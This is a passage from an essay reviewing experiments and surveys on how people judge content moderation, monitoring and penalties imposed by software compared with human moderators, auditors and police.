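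Giving people a hearing is harder still. Meta (2022) found in interviews and other qualitative research that people feel heard when a review is like a dialogue, where they learn the company's reasons and the company learns theirs. Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler think large language models could provide something like this by answering questions about the rules, explaining who made a decision and helping users write an appeal. Some Reddit users found a chatbot's attempts to reform them condescending, which is a reason for caution, but a chatbot that answers questions may annoy people less than one that tries to correct them.

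The label "automated" is ambiguous. Meta gives the example of a reviewer who decides that one image breaks the rules, and software then removes every copy. The other people who posted the image lose their posts to software, but the software is applying a human judgment about someone else's post.

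## Survey experiments that change only who is said to have moderated

Meta has not released its results on telling users who judged their posts, so the public evidence on such labels comes mostly from survey experiments. Researchers show everyone the same post and the same decision, and change only who is said to have made it. In the photography forum example, one group might read that AutoModerator removed the print-shop link and another that a volunteer did. Researchers assign the versions at random, so if the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the label is the likely reason.

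This design avoids the main weakness of the Reddit data, which is that bots and volunteers handle different posts. But in nearly all of these experiments, participants judge a decision that the researchers invented about a stranger's post, so the decision doesn't affect them.

### Impartial algorithms and legitimate experts

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) showed 93 American Facebook users moderation decisions attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of ordinary users. The researchers collected 58 posts that might break Facebook's rules on incitement, hate speech or misinformation, asked 56 other people whether each should come down, and chose nine on which opinion was widely and evenly split. Each participant saw four posts, one for each decision-maker, and each post was described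 at random as removed or left up.

After each decision, participants answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5: whether they were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the case, whether it could be trusted, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. Pan and colleagues summed the answers into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

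Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.78 lower than contractors, but the margin of error was about 1.2 points either way. The researchers wanted a sample large enough to detect a half-point difference, but 93 people were far too few. The study therefore provides little evidence about the choice platforms usually face, between software and a contractor.

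At the end, participants compared all four. About half (51%) named the algorithm as the most impartial, usually because, they said, an algorithm has no beliefs or agenda. Only 9% named the contractor. But 34% named the algorithm as the least trustworthy, almost as many as named the contractor (35%). Half of those who trusted the algorithm least said that it lacks human understanding. Participants who trusted the algorithm often attached conditions, such as that its makers had built it fairly or that a person could overturn its decisions.

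Many people therefore believe that software holds no opinion of anyone, as the impersonality explanation assumes, but in this study that belief did not lead them to give software more authority. Sixteen percent of participants also worried that the platform could program its own biases into the algorithm.

### When the post plainly breaks the rules

*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) had a far larger sample of 2,870 internet users in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. It used comments that few people would defend. Each participant saw either a profane comment or a hateful one, which attacked Mexicans in the American version, Brazilians in the Portuguese one and foreigners in the Dutch one. A notice then said who had removed the comment, either an employee with an ordinary first name, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices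 gave no reason, some linked to the platform's guidelines, and some named the offence.

The label did not significantly change how fair people found the removal or the process, how much they trusted the moderator, or how legitimate they thought the moderator was. For a profane comment removed without a stated reason, the estimated gaps on all four measures were under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

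Transparency was the exception, though the algorithm's advantage was small and appeared only when the notice gave no reason. In that case, people rated the algorithm's removals 4.90 and the employee's 4.66. With a link to the guidelines the ratings were level, and with a specific reason the employee's were slightly higher, at 5.33 to 5.26.

The result is also strange because both notices in that condition contained the same information, and one of the statements people rated was whether users get detailed information about the removal. People may assume that software follows written rules that somebody could look up. The names may also have contributed, since readers could guess what the software looks for from "ModerHate" but could not infer a moderator's criteria from "John".

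When the algorithm was the moderator, linking to the guidelines lowered people's ratings of the removal's fairness by 0.28 points and their trust by 0.26, compared with giving no reason. When the employee was the moderator, the link did not lower fairness ratings and lowered trust only slightly. The researchers suggest that people expect software to tailor its messages, so a general link disappoints them. The result is still a problem for Meta, because a notice that names only the broad policy a post broke is not much more specific than a link.

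Facebook paid for the study through an unrestricted grant, and the researchers say the company had no part in the work. A more important limit is that every participant saw an offensive comment and then saw it removed, so nobody saw ModerHate make a mistake.

Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, also used clear violations but studied the people who report posts. They asked 2,936 Americans to pick one of seven offensive posts and report it through a mock form. Afterward, a third read that human moderators would review the report, a third read that an automated moderator would, and a third read nothing about who would review it.

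People did not rate the automated moderator as more consistent or feel more heard by the human ones, though the researchers had expected both. Consistency ratings averaged 5.55 out of 7 for the automated moderator and 5.54 for the other two groups combined. Ratings of voice, or feeling heard, averaged 5.26 for the human moderators and 5.32 for the others. With about a thousand people in each group, a real difference of more than a fifth of a point would probably have been detectable.

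A text box in which people could describe what was wrong with the post did raise the rating for voice, from 4.94 to 5.67, though it also made the form feel slightly more demanding. There was no sign that the gain depended on who would review the report. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that an appeal form can make people feel heard even if only software will read it. But participants learned who would review the report only after they had finished writing, and they were complaining about somebody else's post. People defending their own posts have more reason to care who reads the defence.

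### When the case is ambiguous

Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, came closer to ordinary social media use. According to Newswise, they recruited nearly 400 people to try what was supposedly a new site for sharing food pictures, which ran on software that imitates other users' posts, comments and likes. Participants logged in over two days and came across a harassing comment from one user to another, which was either unmistakably harsh or ambiguous. The site attributed its moderation to other users, to an AI system or to no specified source.

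People who saw the AI label trusted the decision less and thought the moderation system less accountable than people who read that other users had moderated the comment. This gap appeared when the comment was ambiguous, but when it was clearly harassment, trust was about the same whoever was said to have moderated it. The researchers found no differences in how fair or objective people thought the moderation was.

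Accountability here meant whether the system seemed to act in the interest of all users, which is close to the trustworthy motives component of procedural justice. The AI label therefore made people less likely to believe that someone who cared about users was responsible for the decision, but it did not lower their opinion of the software on the qualities people usually grant to machines.

A possible explanation for these results is that people pay little attention to who moderated a post when they can see for themselves that the decision was right. When they cannot tell, they rely on their opinion of the decision-maker, and many think that software misses nuance. This would explain why Gonçalves and colleagues found no gap, since their comments needed no interpretation. They had expected people to prefer a human moderator for hate speech, which often depends on context, but the hateful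 comment they used was blatant.

This is inconvenient for a platform because the removals people dispute are those of ambiguous posts. The forum's moderators may lose some trust when their filter removes a joke, but they lose none when it removes an obvious advertisement.

### Opposite reactions that cancel out

If an experiment finds no difference between software and human moderators, participants may not care which one moderates, or about as many may prefer software as prefer humans. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar showed 676 people posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They varied whether AI, a person or both together had classified the post, whether the system explained its decision or invited feedback on it, and whether it flagged the post or let it through, for 18 versions in all.

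On average, people trusted the AI as much as the human moderators. But those who thought of machines' accuracy and objectivity trusted the AI more, and those who thought of machines' inability to make subjective judgments trusted it less. Penn State, where Sundar works, reported that participants who could add their own words to the AI's list of terms trusted it as much as a human editor.

Other studies found the same split. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, 30% of participants chose the algorithm as the most trustworthy of the four options and 34% as the least. When Shim and Jhaver invited suggestions for a fairer reporting system, 61 people asked for human reviewers and 24 for AI. An average effect close to zero would offer a platform little reassurance if some users are pleased by the label and others resent it. Such a split would also explain why experiments that differ only slightly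 in wording or participants can produce opposite results.

### Compared with whom?

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, ran the largest of these experiments in the summer of 2023, with 3,000 Americans who matched the national population on the main demographic measures. Participants rated 20 imaginary panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Some panels were made up of experts, such as fact-checkers or specialists in the subject, and some of ordinary people. The remaining options were a computer algorithm, the head of the social media company and a coin toss.

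The researchers told participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. They argue that legitimacy matters most in that situation, because people can accept a decision they like without respecting the authority that made it. Subject specialists scored 4.17 out of 7. The algorithm scored about 2.97, only slightly above the coin's 2.78.

The comparison put the algorithm at some disadvantage. Participants saw each option as a grid that listed its size, its members' qualifications and whether members discussed the case, and for the algorithm all three entries read "not applicable". Favorable entries greatly raised the scores of laypeople. Thirty laypeople who had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the case scored as high as the specialists, provided that the group was politically balanced or nationally representative. Telling participants that the company had tested the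 algorithm's accuracy might have raised its score too.

The comparison with experts is also of little use for understanding most real moderation. The table gives some of the differences between software and its alternatives as a share of each scale's full range, so that studies with different scales can be compared.

| Study | Software compared with | Rating | Score of software |
|---|---|---|---|
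| Pan and colleagues | Expert panel | Legitimacy | 9% lower |
| Pan and colleagues | Paid contractor | Legitimacy | 4% lower, not significant |
| Pan and colleagues | Jury of users | Legitimacy | 1% lower, not significant |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | Company employee | Legitimacy | Less than 1% lower, not significant |
| Martel and colleagues | Three subject specialists | Legitimacy | 20% lower |
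| Martel and colleagues | Three random users of the platform | Legitimacy | 3% lower |
| Shim and Jhaver | Human moderators or nobody named | Consistency | Less than 1% higher, not significant |

People rate software as much less legitimate than experts, but only slightly less legitimate than other human moderators. No large platform can have a panel of experts review every comment, so for most posts the alternative to software is a volunteer or a contractor who has only a few seconds to decide. The experiments give little reason to think that people find software illegitimate compared with these moderators, and no reason to think that they find it more legitimate.

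Experts could still help handle appeals, set the rules, or check the software. Martel and colleagues suggest that expert or lay panels could define the standards engineers use to train and test an algorithm, and that some of the panels' legitimacy might then carry over to the algorithm. They did not test whether it does.

### Agreement or process?

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, legitimacy ratings depended more on whether participants agreed with a decision than on who made it. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each post ought to come down, and the researchers measured how closely the randomly assigned decision matched that rating. Each step closer to agreement added 1.87 points to the legitimacy score, a difference of about 7.5 points between full disagreement and full agreement. The highest-rated decision-maker, a panel of experts, scored only 1.8 points above the lowest-rated,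 the algorithm, which is about the effect of one step on the agreement scale.

Expert panels also had about the same lead over algorithms whether or not people agreed with the decision, although a sample of 93 could easily have missed a modest difference. The political scientist James Gibson, whose work on courts was the source of most of the survey questions, argues that a legitimate institution has a reserve of goodwill that helps people put up with rulings they dislike. If expert panels had such a reserve, their lead should have been widest among people who disagreed with the decision.

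Several participants said they distrusted the decision-maker because of the bad decisions they had just seen in the survey, though a computer had generated those decisions at random.

*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports a similar result from outside the West. In the experiment, 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan judged decisions about morally, emotionally or politically charged posts. Each decision was attributed to an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organisation. In both countries, agreement with the decision raised perceived legitimacy most consistently, while the source had little direct effect.

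The label made little difference even though these posts were borderline, which counts against the idea that software loses trust when cases are ambiguous. *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, an Oxford thesis on TikTok in the same region, describes governments that have politicised moderation and a company that presents it as apolitical, with nobody clearly accountable for the result. People who suspect the government's motives might not think much worse of an algorithm, which could explain the small difference.

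The experiment in Indonesia and Pakistan also varied whether users could contest the decision. Perceived legitimacy was highest when an algorithm made a contestable decision that people agreed with. It fell significantly when they disagreed with such a decision, which is when a right of appeal is supposed to help. Perhaps the offer of an appeal reminded people that the algorithm could be wrong, or perhaps they did not believe that an appeal would change anything. The pattern is complicated and the sample was only about 300 people in each country, so the result should be replicated before anyone designs an appeals system around it.

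These results seem to contradict Katsaros and colleagues' survey of sanctioned Twitter users, in which fair treatment was more closely related than agreement to how fair people thought the whole process was. Much of the conflict comes from what each study counted as process. In the experiments it was a few words naming the decision-maker, while the Twitter survey covered how people felt the platform had treated them overall. The label is a very small part of that treatment, so its weak effect does not show that treatment matters little.

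The studies also differed in how much participants' agreement with the decisions could vary. Pan and colleagues chose posts that people disagreed about and decided each case by chance, so agreement was bound to vary widely. Everyone in the Twitter survey had had one of their own tweets removed. If most of them were about equally unhappy with the removal, agreement could not explain much of the difference between them, however much it mattered to each person.

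Each study's measure also favoured the factor that came out strongest in that study. Pan and colleagues included satisfaction with how the decision-maker had handled the case among their five legitimacy questions, and it is hard to be satisfied with a decision one thinks is wrong. The Twitter researchers asked whether the process was fair, and people who call a process respectful and consistent are likely to call it fair too. Because the two studies measured different outcomes, both could be right.

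The experiments are stronger evidence about causes than the survey because they randomly assigned both the label and the outcome. Users' existing views of Twitter may have shaped all their answers to the survey.

Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment partly tests the Twitter researchers' view, because it randomly varied one real element of treatment, the explanation. When an algorithm had removed a profane comment, naming the specific offence raised the transparency rating by 0.41 points. It had no detectable effect on how fair people found the process or the removal. People who agreed with the removed comment found both less fair. The removal's fairness rating fell by 0.13 points for each step of agreement on a seven-point scale, or nearly 0.8 points from one end to the other.

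This evidence favours agreement over process, but only for onlookers. An onlooker who has just read a vile comment does not need to be told why it was removed, but its author may badly need an explanation. To settle the dispute, a platform would have to give a specific reason or a proper hearing to some of the people it has actually sanctioned and not to others, then ask them all whether they accepted the decision and whether they agreed with it.

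If agreement matters as much as the experiments suggest, the legitimacy of moderation software may depend mostly on its decisions and less on who is said to have made them. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the judgments of 863 registered users with those of an AI system and of professional moderators on the same real comments from an American publisher's site, all of which raised concerns such as violence, hate speech or personal attacks. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments, and their choices were closer to the AI's than to those of the professionals, who were stricter.

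The comparison is slightly uneven, because the AI only decided whether to publish a comment before review or hold it, while the professionals made the final decision. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content*, a summary of the study, cautions that the result does not make AI more accurate or more legitimate than professional moderation. The users also did not know who had made each decision. Still, if they had judged each enforcer by its decisions alone, they would have had fewer complaints about the software than about the professionals.

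### Ratings from people with nothing at stake

The people in these experiments were bystanders or, at most, complainants. That choice is defensible. Pan and colleagues point out that an institution's legitimacy depends on the attitudes of the whole public, and that most users never have a dispute with a moderator. If onlookers think a platform's moderation is bad, the platform may lose them or face new laws. Gonçalves and colleagues also note that it would be unethical to ask people to write hateful posts so that researchers could remove them.

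The impersonality explanation is about how it feels to be judged, and bystanders are not being judged. The relational model of authority also explains little about bystanders, because they learn nothing about their own standing from the removal of a stranger's post. The experiments therefore mostly test the machine heuristic, in its positive and negative forms. Even if bystanders react the same way to software and human moderators, sanctioned users could still feel less hurt by software.

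Post authors and onlookers probably also differ in how much they want moderation. People tend to think that harmful content influences others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that onlookers therefore favor removal more than post authors do, and warn that a label could affect post authors more strongly or even in the opposite direction.

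When bystanders in Pan and colleagues' study compared four decision-makers, half called the algorithm the most impartial. In the Shim and Jhaver experiment, where people saw only one label, they rated an automated moderator no more consistent than a human one. Someone who loses a post also gets a notice from only one source, so any belief that machines are more impartial may not come to mind.

None of these researchers checked whether people later followed any rules. Shim and Jhaver came closest by asking how likely people were to use the reporting form again, and the answers did not differ significantly by moderator. Martel and colleagues say that future work should look at repeat violations and complaints about decisions. Katsaros and colleagues could compare ratings with behaviour on Twitter, but the relationship was weak. A gap of a few per cent in stated legitimacy between software and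 contractors would probably change compliance too little to detect.

### Language models as the named moderator

Most participants read the words "algorithm" or "automated", and most of the research took place before people had much experience with chatbots. Gonçalves and colleagues collected their data in April 2020. Martel and colleagues ran their survey after the release of ChatGPT but still offered participants only a generic "computer algorithm". Platforms such as Meta are now moving reviews to language models, so the labels in these experiments describe a kind of moderation that is being replaced.

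Better software could change the pattern in ambiguous cases, where it did worst, because the main complaint was that it could not understand context. Martel and colleagues mention an experiment in which people's trust in AI rose sharply after they talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. They suggest that contact with accurate automated moderation could similarly increase people's trust in it.

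Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, is more doubtful that accuracy should be the main goal. Huang argues that a single accuracy figure hides the difference between easy and hard cases, and that what matters in governing a platform is whether people accept its decisions. On this view, language models are best used to write good explanations, give human reviewers context and let users take part more interactively. The survey experiments partly support this view. Explanations raised ratings of transparency, and the text box gave people a stronger sense of voice, while who was said to have moderated had little effect on either once the decision had been explained.

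There still seems to be no published experiment in which people learn that a language model removed their post and researchers then track what they do. Recent experiments with labels test milder interventions than removal. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), people wrote notes on misleading posts and received comments labeled as coming from either a human expert or an AI, though a language model wrote all of them. The same design would work for removal explanations, and it would solve an old problem in comparing bots with volunteers, whose messages usually differ in wording as well as in source.

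In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how much they trusted a commenter labeled as human, AI or a mixture of the two. Average trust was 3.69 for the human label and 2.93 for the AI label, with the mixtures in between. A commenter without a label scored 2.83, about the same as one labeled AI. The human label therefore raised trust, and the AI label did not detectably lower it.

These were comments, not sanctions, so the result may not apply to removals. If it does, a platform that currently tells users nothing would lose little by disclosing when software made a decision, and might gain more by disclosing when a person did.

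## Experiments on being judged or monitored by software instead of a person

In most of the label experiments, people read about a stranger's post. Psychologists and economists have put participants closer to the position of a sanctioned person, either by asking how they would feel if software monitored them at work or by having software check their claims in a game for money. Few of these researchers punished anyone for breaking a rule, but some measured how much people feared being judged, which Zhou and colleagues could only guess at in their Reddit study.

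### Choosing the algorithm to avoid being judged

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 people. They expected participants to accept close tracking more readily from software alone, because no person would be judging them.

In the first experiment, 117 students expected to take a practice aptitude test while an app tracked details such as the time they spent on each question. They could choose a version run by an algorithm or one in which an analyst also examined the data. The researchers told them that both versions improved scores by 65% and sent feedback by text message. About 79% chose the algorithm. When students later described being tracked, 17% of those who thought only software was involved mentioned feeling judged, compared with 36% of those who thought a person was involved.

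In the second experiment, 215 MBA students compared two job offers. Both employers gave staff a badge that recorded their social interactions, but one had an algorithm analyse the data and the other a person. The students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 out of 7 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the person. They also expected to worry less about other people's disapproval with the algorithm (3.95 against 4.70). In the researchers' statistical model, this fear of judgment accounted for about half of the 0.88-point preference for the algorithm. This is the most direct support for the impersonality explanation, but the students rated their fears and the jobs in the same sitting, so those who disliked an offer may have rated everything about it worse.

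People also preferred software less strongly when they had nothing to compare it with. The gap in acceptance was 1.29 points when the students rated both versions of the app. In two larger experiments, with 1,101 and 1,003 people, each person read about only one kind of tracking, and the gaps were 0.40 and 0.51 points. These smaller gaps are the better guide to how sanctioned users would react, because those users also hear from only one source.

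People still expected to feel judged when software monitored them. In the last experiment, people imagined working in a call centre with a smartwatch that tracked them. Their agreement that they would feel evaluated or judged averaged 5.27 out of 7 with software and 5.81 with a person. In another experiment, 82% of people who imagined a job without monitoring liked their situation, compared with 47% of those who imagined monitoring by software and about 41% of those who imagined monitoring by a person.

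That experiment also varied which company the human analyst worked for. Among people who disliked the monitoring, intentions to quit averaged 3.96 with software, 4.29 with an analyst from an outside company and 4.63 with an analyst from their own company. The difference between the two analysts was not quite significant, but it was in the direction the group-value model predicts. The photographer might therefore mind a removal less if the volunteer who made it were not a fellow photographer.

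### Resisting the algorithm

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) first asked 107 people to recall one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. People remembered feeling less free under AI (2.81 against 3.32 out of 7) and having a stronger wish to avoid, criticise or "game" the monitoring (3.54 against 2.93).

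The researchers then set up surveillance of their own. Groups of students met on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched. The feed was an ordinary Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

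Schlund and Zitek had either an AI or a human assistant watch 157 students as they came up with ideas for attractions. When asked for feedback on the study, 31% of the students watched by the AI criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of those watched by the assistant. The AI group also came up with fewer attractions, averaging 6.1 against 8.4. However, the assistant had criticised the students aloud and then left, while the AI had criticised them in writing and stayed. They therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, using written messages and a constant presence in both conditions. The differences were smaller but remained. About 12% criticised the AI and nobody criticised the assistant, and the AI group averaged 6.2 ideas against 7.7 for the other group.

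Schlund and Zitek interpret the complaints and the drop in ideas as resistance by people trying to regain their freedom. Their data support this for the complaints, which were more common among people who felt less autonomy, but lower autonomy did not explain the drop in ideas. Perhaps people work harder for someone whose good opinion they want, and produced fewer ideas under software because they felt less judged. People may also have complained more about the software because criticising a research assistant is ruder.

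### Help, evaluation and a wrong verdict

Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the monitoring explains the disagreement, because people welcome software that helps them but resist software that evaluates them. For example, if a smartwatch misses a bike ride and only the wearer sees the result, the error does no harm because the wearer knows about the ride. If an insurer uses the result to set a premium, the error affects what the wearer pays.

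To test whether the purpose of monitoring mattered, both pairs of researchers told some people that the monitoring would only provide feedback and others that the employer would use the results. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

| Experiment | Use of the results | What people rated | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast | Feedback only | Willingness to accept tracking | 3.28 | 2.81 |
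| Raveendhran and Fast | Personnel decisions | Willingness to accept tracking | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Schlund and Zitek | Feedback only | Felt autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Schlund and Zitek | Performance evaluation | Felt autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 |

Schlund and Zitek had 814 participants imagine selling things by telephone. As the researchers had predicted, participants felt less autonomy under software than under a person when the employer was evaluating staff, but not significantly less when it was only giving feedback. Raveendhran and Fast's participants, however, preferred software even when the employer would use the data for personnel decisions, so the employer's purpose cannot fully explain how people react to software.

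The kind of information probably matters as well. A badge that records every conversation at work picks up things people might not want a colleague to know, whereas the employer already has a claim to hear a sales call. In the smartwatch experiment, participants felt less judged by software than by a person, by 0.71 points when it tracked health behaviour unrelated to the job and by 0.36 when it tracked job performance, though the difference between the two gaps just missed significance. The stakes also differed, since most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants were imagining how tracking would feel, while Schlund and Zitek's students had just received a criticism that some of them thought was wrong, with one complaining that the AI "wasn't that accurate".

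A removed post resembles the Zoom experiments more than the badge. The photographer published the post for people to read, so hiding it from a human moderator has little value, and the removal notice is an unwelcome judgment that may be wrong. Software that scans private messages might fit Raveendhran and Fast's experiments better.

Both sets of results can also be true of the same person, who may fear what a human observer will think and also that software will misread what they did. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) similarly argues that online freelancers' responses to algorithmic surveillance depend on whether they think it strips their work of its context.

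### When the news is bad

If a sanction hurts partly because a person has passed judgment, people should take unfavourable decisions better from software. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) ran ten studies of how people react to favourable and unfavourable decisions, such as whether to accept a customer's application. People reacted less positively to a favourable decision made by an algorithm than to one made by a person. The difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions.

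The researchers' explanation is that people take credit for success and look elsewhere for the causes of failure. Customers accepted by a person can more easily think they earned it than customers accepted by software. Rejected customers blame the decision-maker "no matter who or what made the decision", according to Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, in a Knowledge at Wharton article.

This result is discouraging for the impersonality explanation. A removal is bad news, and bad news reduced some of software's disadvantage without giving it a clear advantage. However, a rejected applicant has done nothing wrong, while a person who has broken a rule may have more to be ashamed of and so more to gain from a decision-maker that has no opinion of them.

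Yalcin and colleagues studied applications rather than reversals, but their results for favorable decisions may matter for appeals. The photographer may feel less vindicated if software restores the post than if a volunteer does.

### Less outrage at unfair software

People who doubt that software can dislike them may also doubt that it can be prejudiced. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments based on a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and then abandoned. The tool had marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants read about similar discrimination by either an algorithm or a human recruiter.

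In eight studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attribute this "algorithmic outrage deficit" to people being less likely to see the algorithm's decisions as motivated by prejudice. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. The participants included Americans recruited online, a sample meant to represent the British population, and employees of Norwegian technology firms.

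This supports the premise that people do not think software has opinions. But people can think a process is unfair without having anyone to be angry with, so less anger does not necessarily mean they find the treatment fairer, as Newman and colleagues' findings on layoffs and promotions suggest.

People's weaker outrage at algorithms could make unfair enforcement harder to stop. Suppose a volunteer moderator on a photography forum kept removing portraits of same-sex couples as "nudity" while leaving up similar portraits of other couples. Members would probably suspect prejudice, and might complain together or leave. If a classifier did the same, they might blame a technical fault. Bigman and colleagues note that outrage moves people to punish unfairness and act collectively, and they worry that its absence could weaken action against systematic discrimination. The classifier would also repeat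 its mistake on every forum that used it. The researchers considered whether this larger scale would make people angrier at algorithms than at individuals, but found that people were less angry at algorithms.

A platform therefore should not take a lack of protest as evidence that users think its software is legitimate. These participants were onlookers, though, and people who have lost their own portraits may be angry enough to protest even if they don't know whom to blame.

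### Lying to a machine

Fear of other people's judgment also makes people behave better. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) measured how much worse people behave without it. In the first of two experiments, 468 students in Zurich each tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the results, earning two Swiss francs for every successful toss. Nobody could check whether they were lying. Some students reported to a researcher by voice call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or answered an automated system that used recordings of the researchers' voices.

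The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could estimate how often a group did. Honest students would succeed half the time. If students misreport a share *m* of their unsuccessful tosses, the share they report as successful is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 2p - 1$$

In the first round of the experiment, students who used the form reported success on 62% of their tosses, which means they lied about 24% of the unsuccessful ones. Those who called a researcher reported 53.5%, which means they lied about 7%. Over both rounds, the rates of lying were 23.4% for the form and 7.6% for the call. The rate for the automated voice was 20.2%, so hearing a human voice made little difference without a person there. The rate for text chat with a person was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate for a call.

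Cohn and colleagues have good evidence that shame, not fear of being caught, kept the callers honest. Cautious people, who should worry most about getting caught, did not lie significantly less than others. The difference between reporting to a person and reporting to a machine also came from implausible claims. About 21% of students who reported to a machine claimed eight or more successes, compared with 8% of those who reported to a person and the 5.5% expected by chance. Luckier-than-average but believable scores of six or seven were about equally common in both groups.

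In the second experiment, 380 new students reported one set of tosses online and then chose how to report another. They split almost evenly between a call and the form, but each additional success a student had claimed in the first set raised the chance of choosing the form by about four percentage points. People who misreport apparently prefer reporting to a machine. Some participants in Raveendhran and Fast's experiments may have favored algorithmic tracking because they wanted to get away with more, though the experiments did not test this.

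Impersonal enforcement can therefore weaken restraint. If the photographer avoids advertising because they would be embarrassed in front of the volunteers, handing enforcement to a bot removes that reason and leaves only fear of detection, or their own sense that the rule is right. The Reddit figures fit this, since people moderated by bots went on posting more than others but showed no sign of breaking fewer rules.

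The loss of shame is not always harmful. Raveendhran and Fast cite research in which people disclosed more sensitive information when they believed their interviewer was automated. Someone appealing a removal to a bot might therefore be more willing to admit that they had lost their temper, but also more willing to claim that a stolen photograph was their own.

### When the software can punish

Nobody could catch the students in Zurich, but enforcement software does catch people, and many expect it to be strict. *The computer judge* reports two experiments with 551 people. Participants expected a computer judge to convict more readily than a human one. The main hypotheses were not supported, so this result is tentative. But if people think machines need less evidence to convict, fear of software might make up for the lack of shame.

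Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, compared audits by a person and by software in an experiment with 170 students in Germany. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student in each session then won €15 times the number they had reported, unless an audit found that they had overstated it. Either the experimenter, who drew numbered balls from urns, or a computer algorithm carried out the audit. Nearly all the cards were twos, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

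The chance of a check rose with the number reported, and the chance of a penalty after a check rose with the size of the lie. For a student who drew *a* and reported *r*, the two steps combine to

$$P(\text{penalty}) = \frac{r}{10} \times \frac{r-a}{r} = \frac{r-a}{10}$$

A student who drew a two and claimed a six therefore had a 40% chance of a penalty, which cut the prize to €15, and a 60% chance of collecting €90. Lying was worth €60 on average, compared with €30 for honesty. Half of the students learned these rules. The others knew only that a person or an algorithm would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

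| Auditor | Rules | Honest | Overstated a little | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Software | Disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person | Secret | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Software | Secret | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, it made no difference whether software or a person applied them. When the rules were secret, those who lied overstated their cards by an average of 3.7 to the software and 3.1 to a person. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups. A large majority of students thought that people made more errors than machines and used more discretion, so if fear of detection had governed their choices, they should have been more careful with the software. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that overstating a number feels like lying when told to a person but more like gambling when told to a machine.

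The comparison between software and a person under secret rules rests on only 39 students who lied, and it barely reached significance (p = 0.044). The evidence that secrecy itself encourages bigger lies to software is stronger, as the overstatement rose from 2.4 to 3.7 (p < 0.0001). The experiment also differs from a suspension, where the user only loses, because even students who were caught went home with money.

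Protte and Mir Djawadi also mention a similar result from research on drivers outside the laboratory. Uber tracks its drivers more closely than taxi firms do, yet its drivers took more detours at their passengers' expense during surge pricing. Pay and working conditions differ between the two jobs, so the software may not be the cause.

A classifier's threshold is usually secret, so most users are like the students who did not know the rules. In this experiment, disclosure did not significantly increase the share of honest students. Among those the software audited, students who knew the rules were far less likely to claim a six and far more likely to tell a smaller lie. Publishing more about how a platform enforces its rules might similarly reduce blatant violations but lead to more posts written to stay just within what the software allows.

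## Speed and phone cameras compared with police officers

Drivers pay their penalties with their own money, unlike the students in the German audit experiment. In many countries, either a camera or a police officer can catch drivers for the same offence. Drivers also know the rule, because speed limits are posted by the road. Traffic enforcement therefore shows how people react to a real penalty from a machine when they already know what it checks.

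In Queensland, the Australian state where much of the research took place, a speed camera photographs the vehicle and the authorities post a fine to its registered owner. The owner can pay, dispute the fine or name another driver. A police officer who stops a speeding car talks to the driver on the spot.

### Consistent but unfair

In *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, Wells (2008) studied British drivers who had been caught by speed cameras. She read online forums, held focus groups with 29 drivers and watched 20 sessions of a speed awareness course. Speeding in Britain is a strict-liability offence, so a driver who exceeds the limit by accident is as guilty as one who does it on purpose.

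Many of the drivers complained that cameras treated everyone alike, and found the system "too impartial, neutral, and consistent". They wanted to explain themselves to an officer who could consider why they had been speeding and how dangerous it had been, and who could decide not to charge them. Weber expected this conflict between impersonal rules and the wish for justice in a particular case. For these drivers, respect meant being treated as an individual, so identical treatment felt disrespectful.

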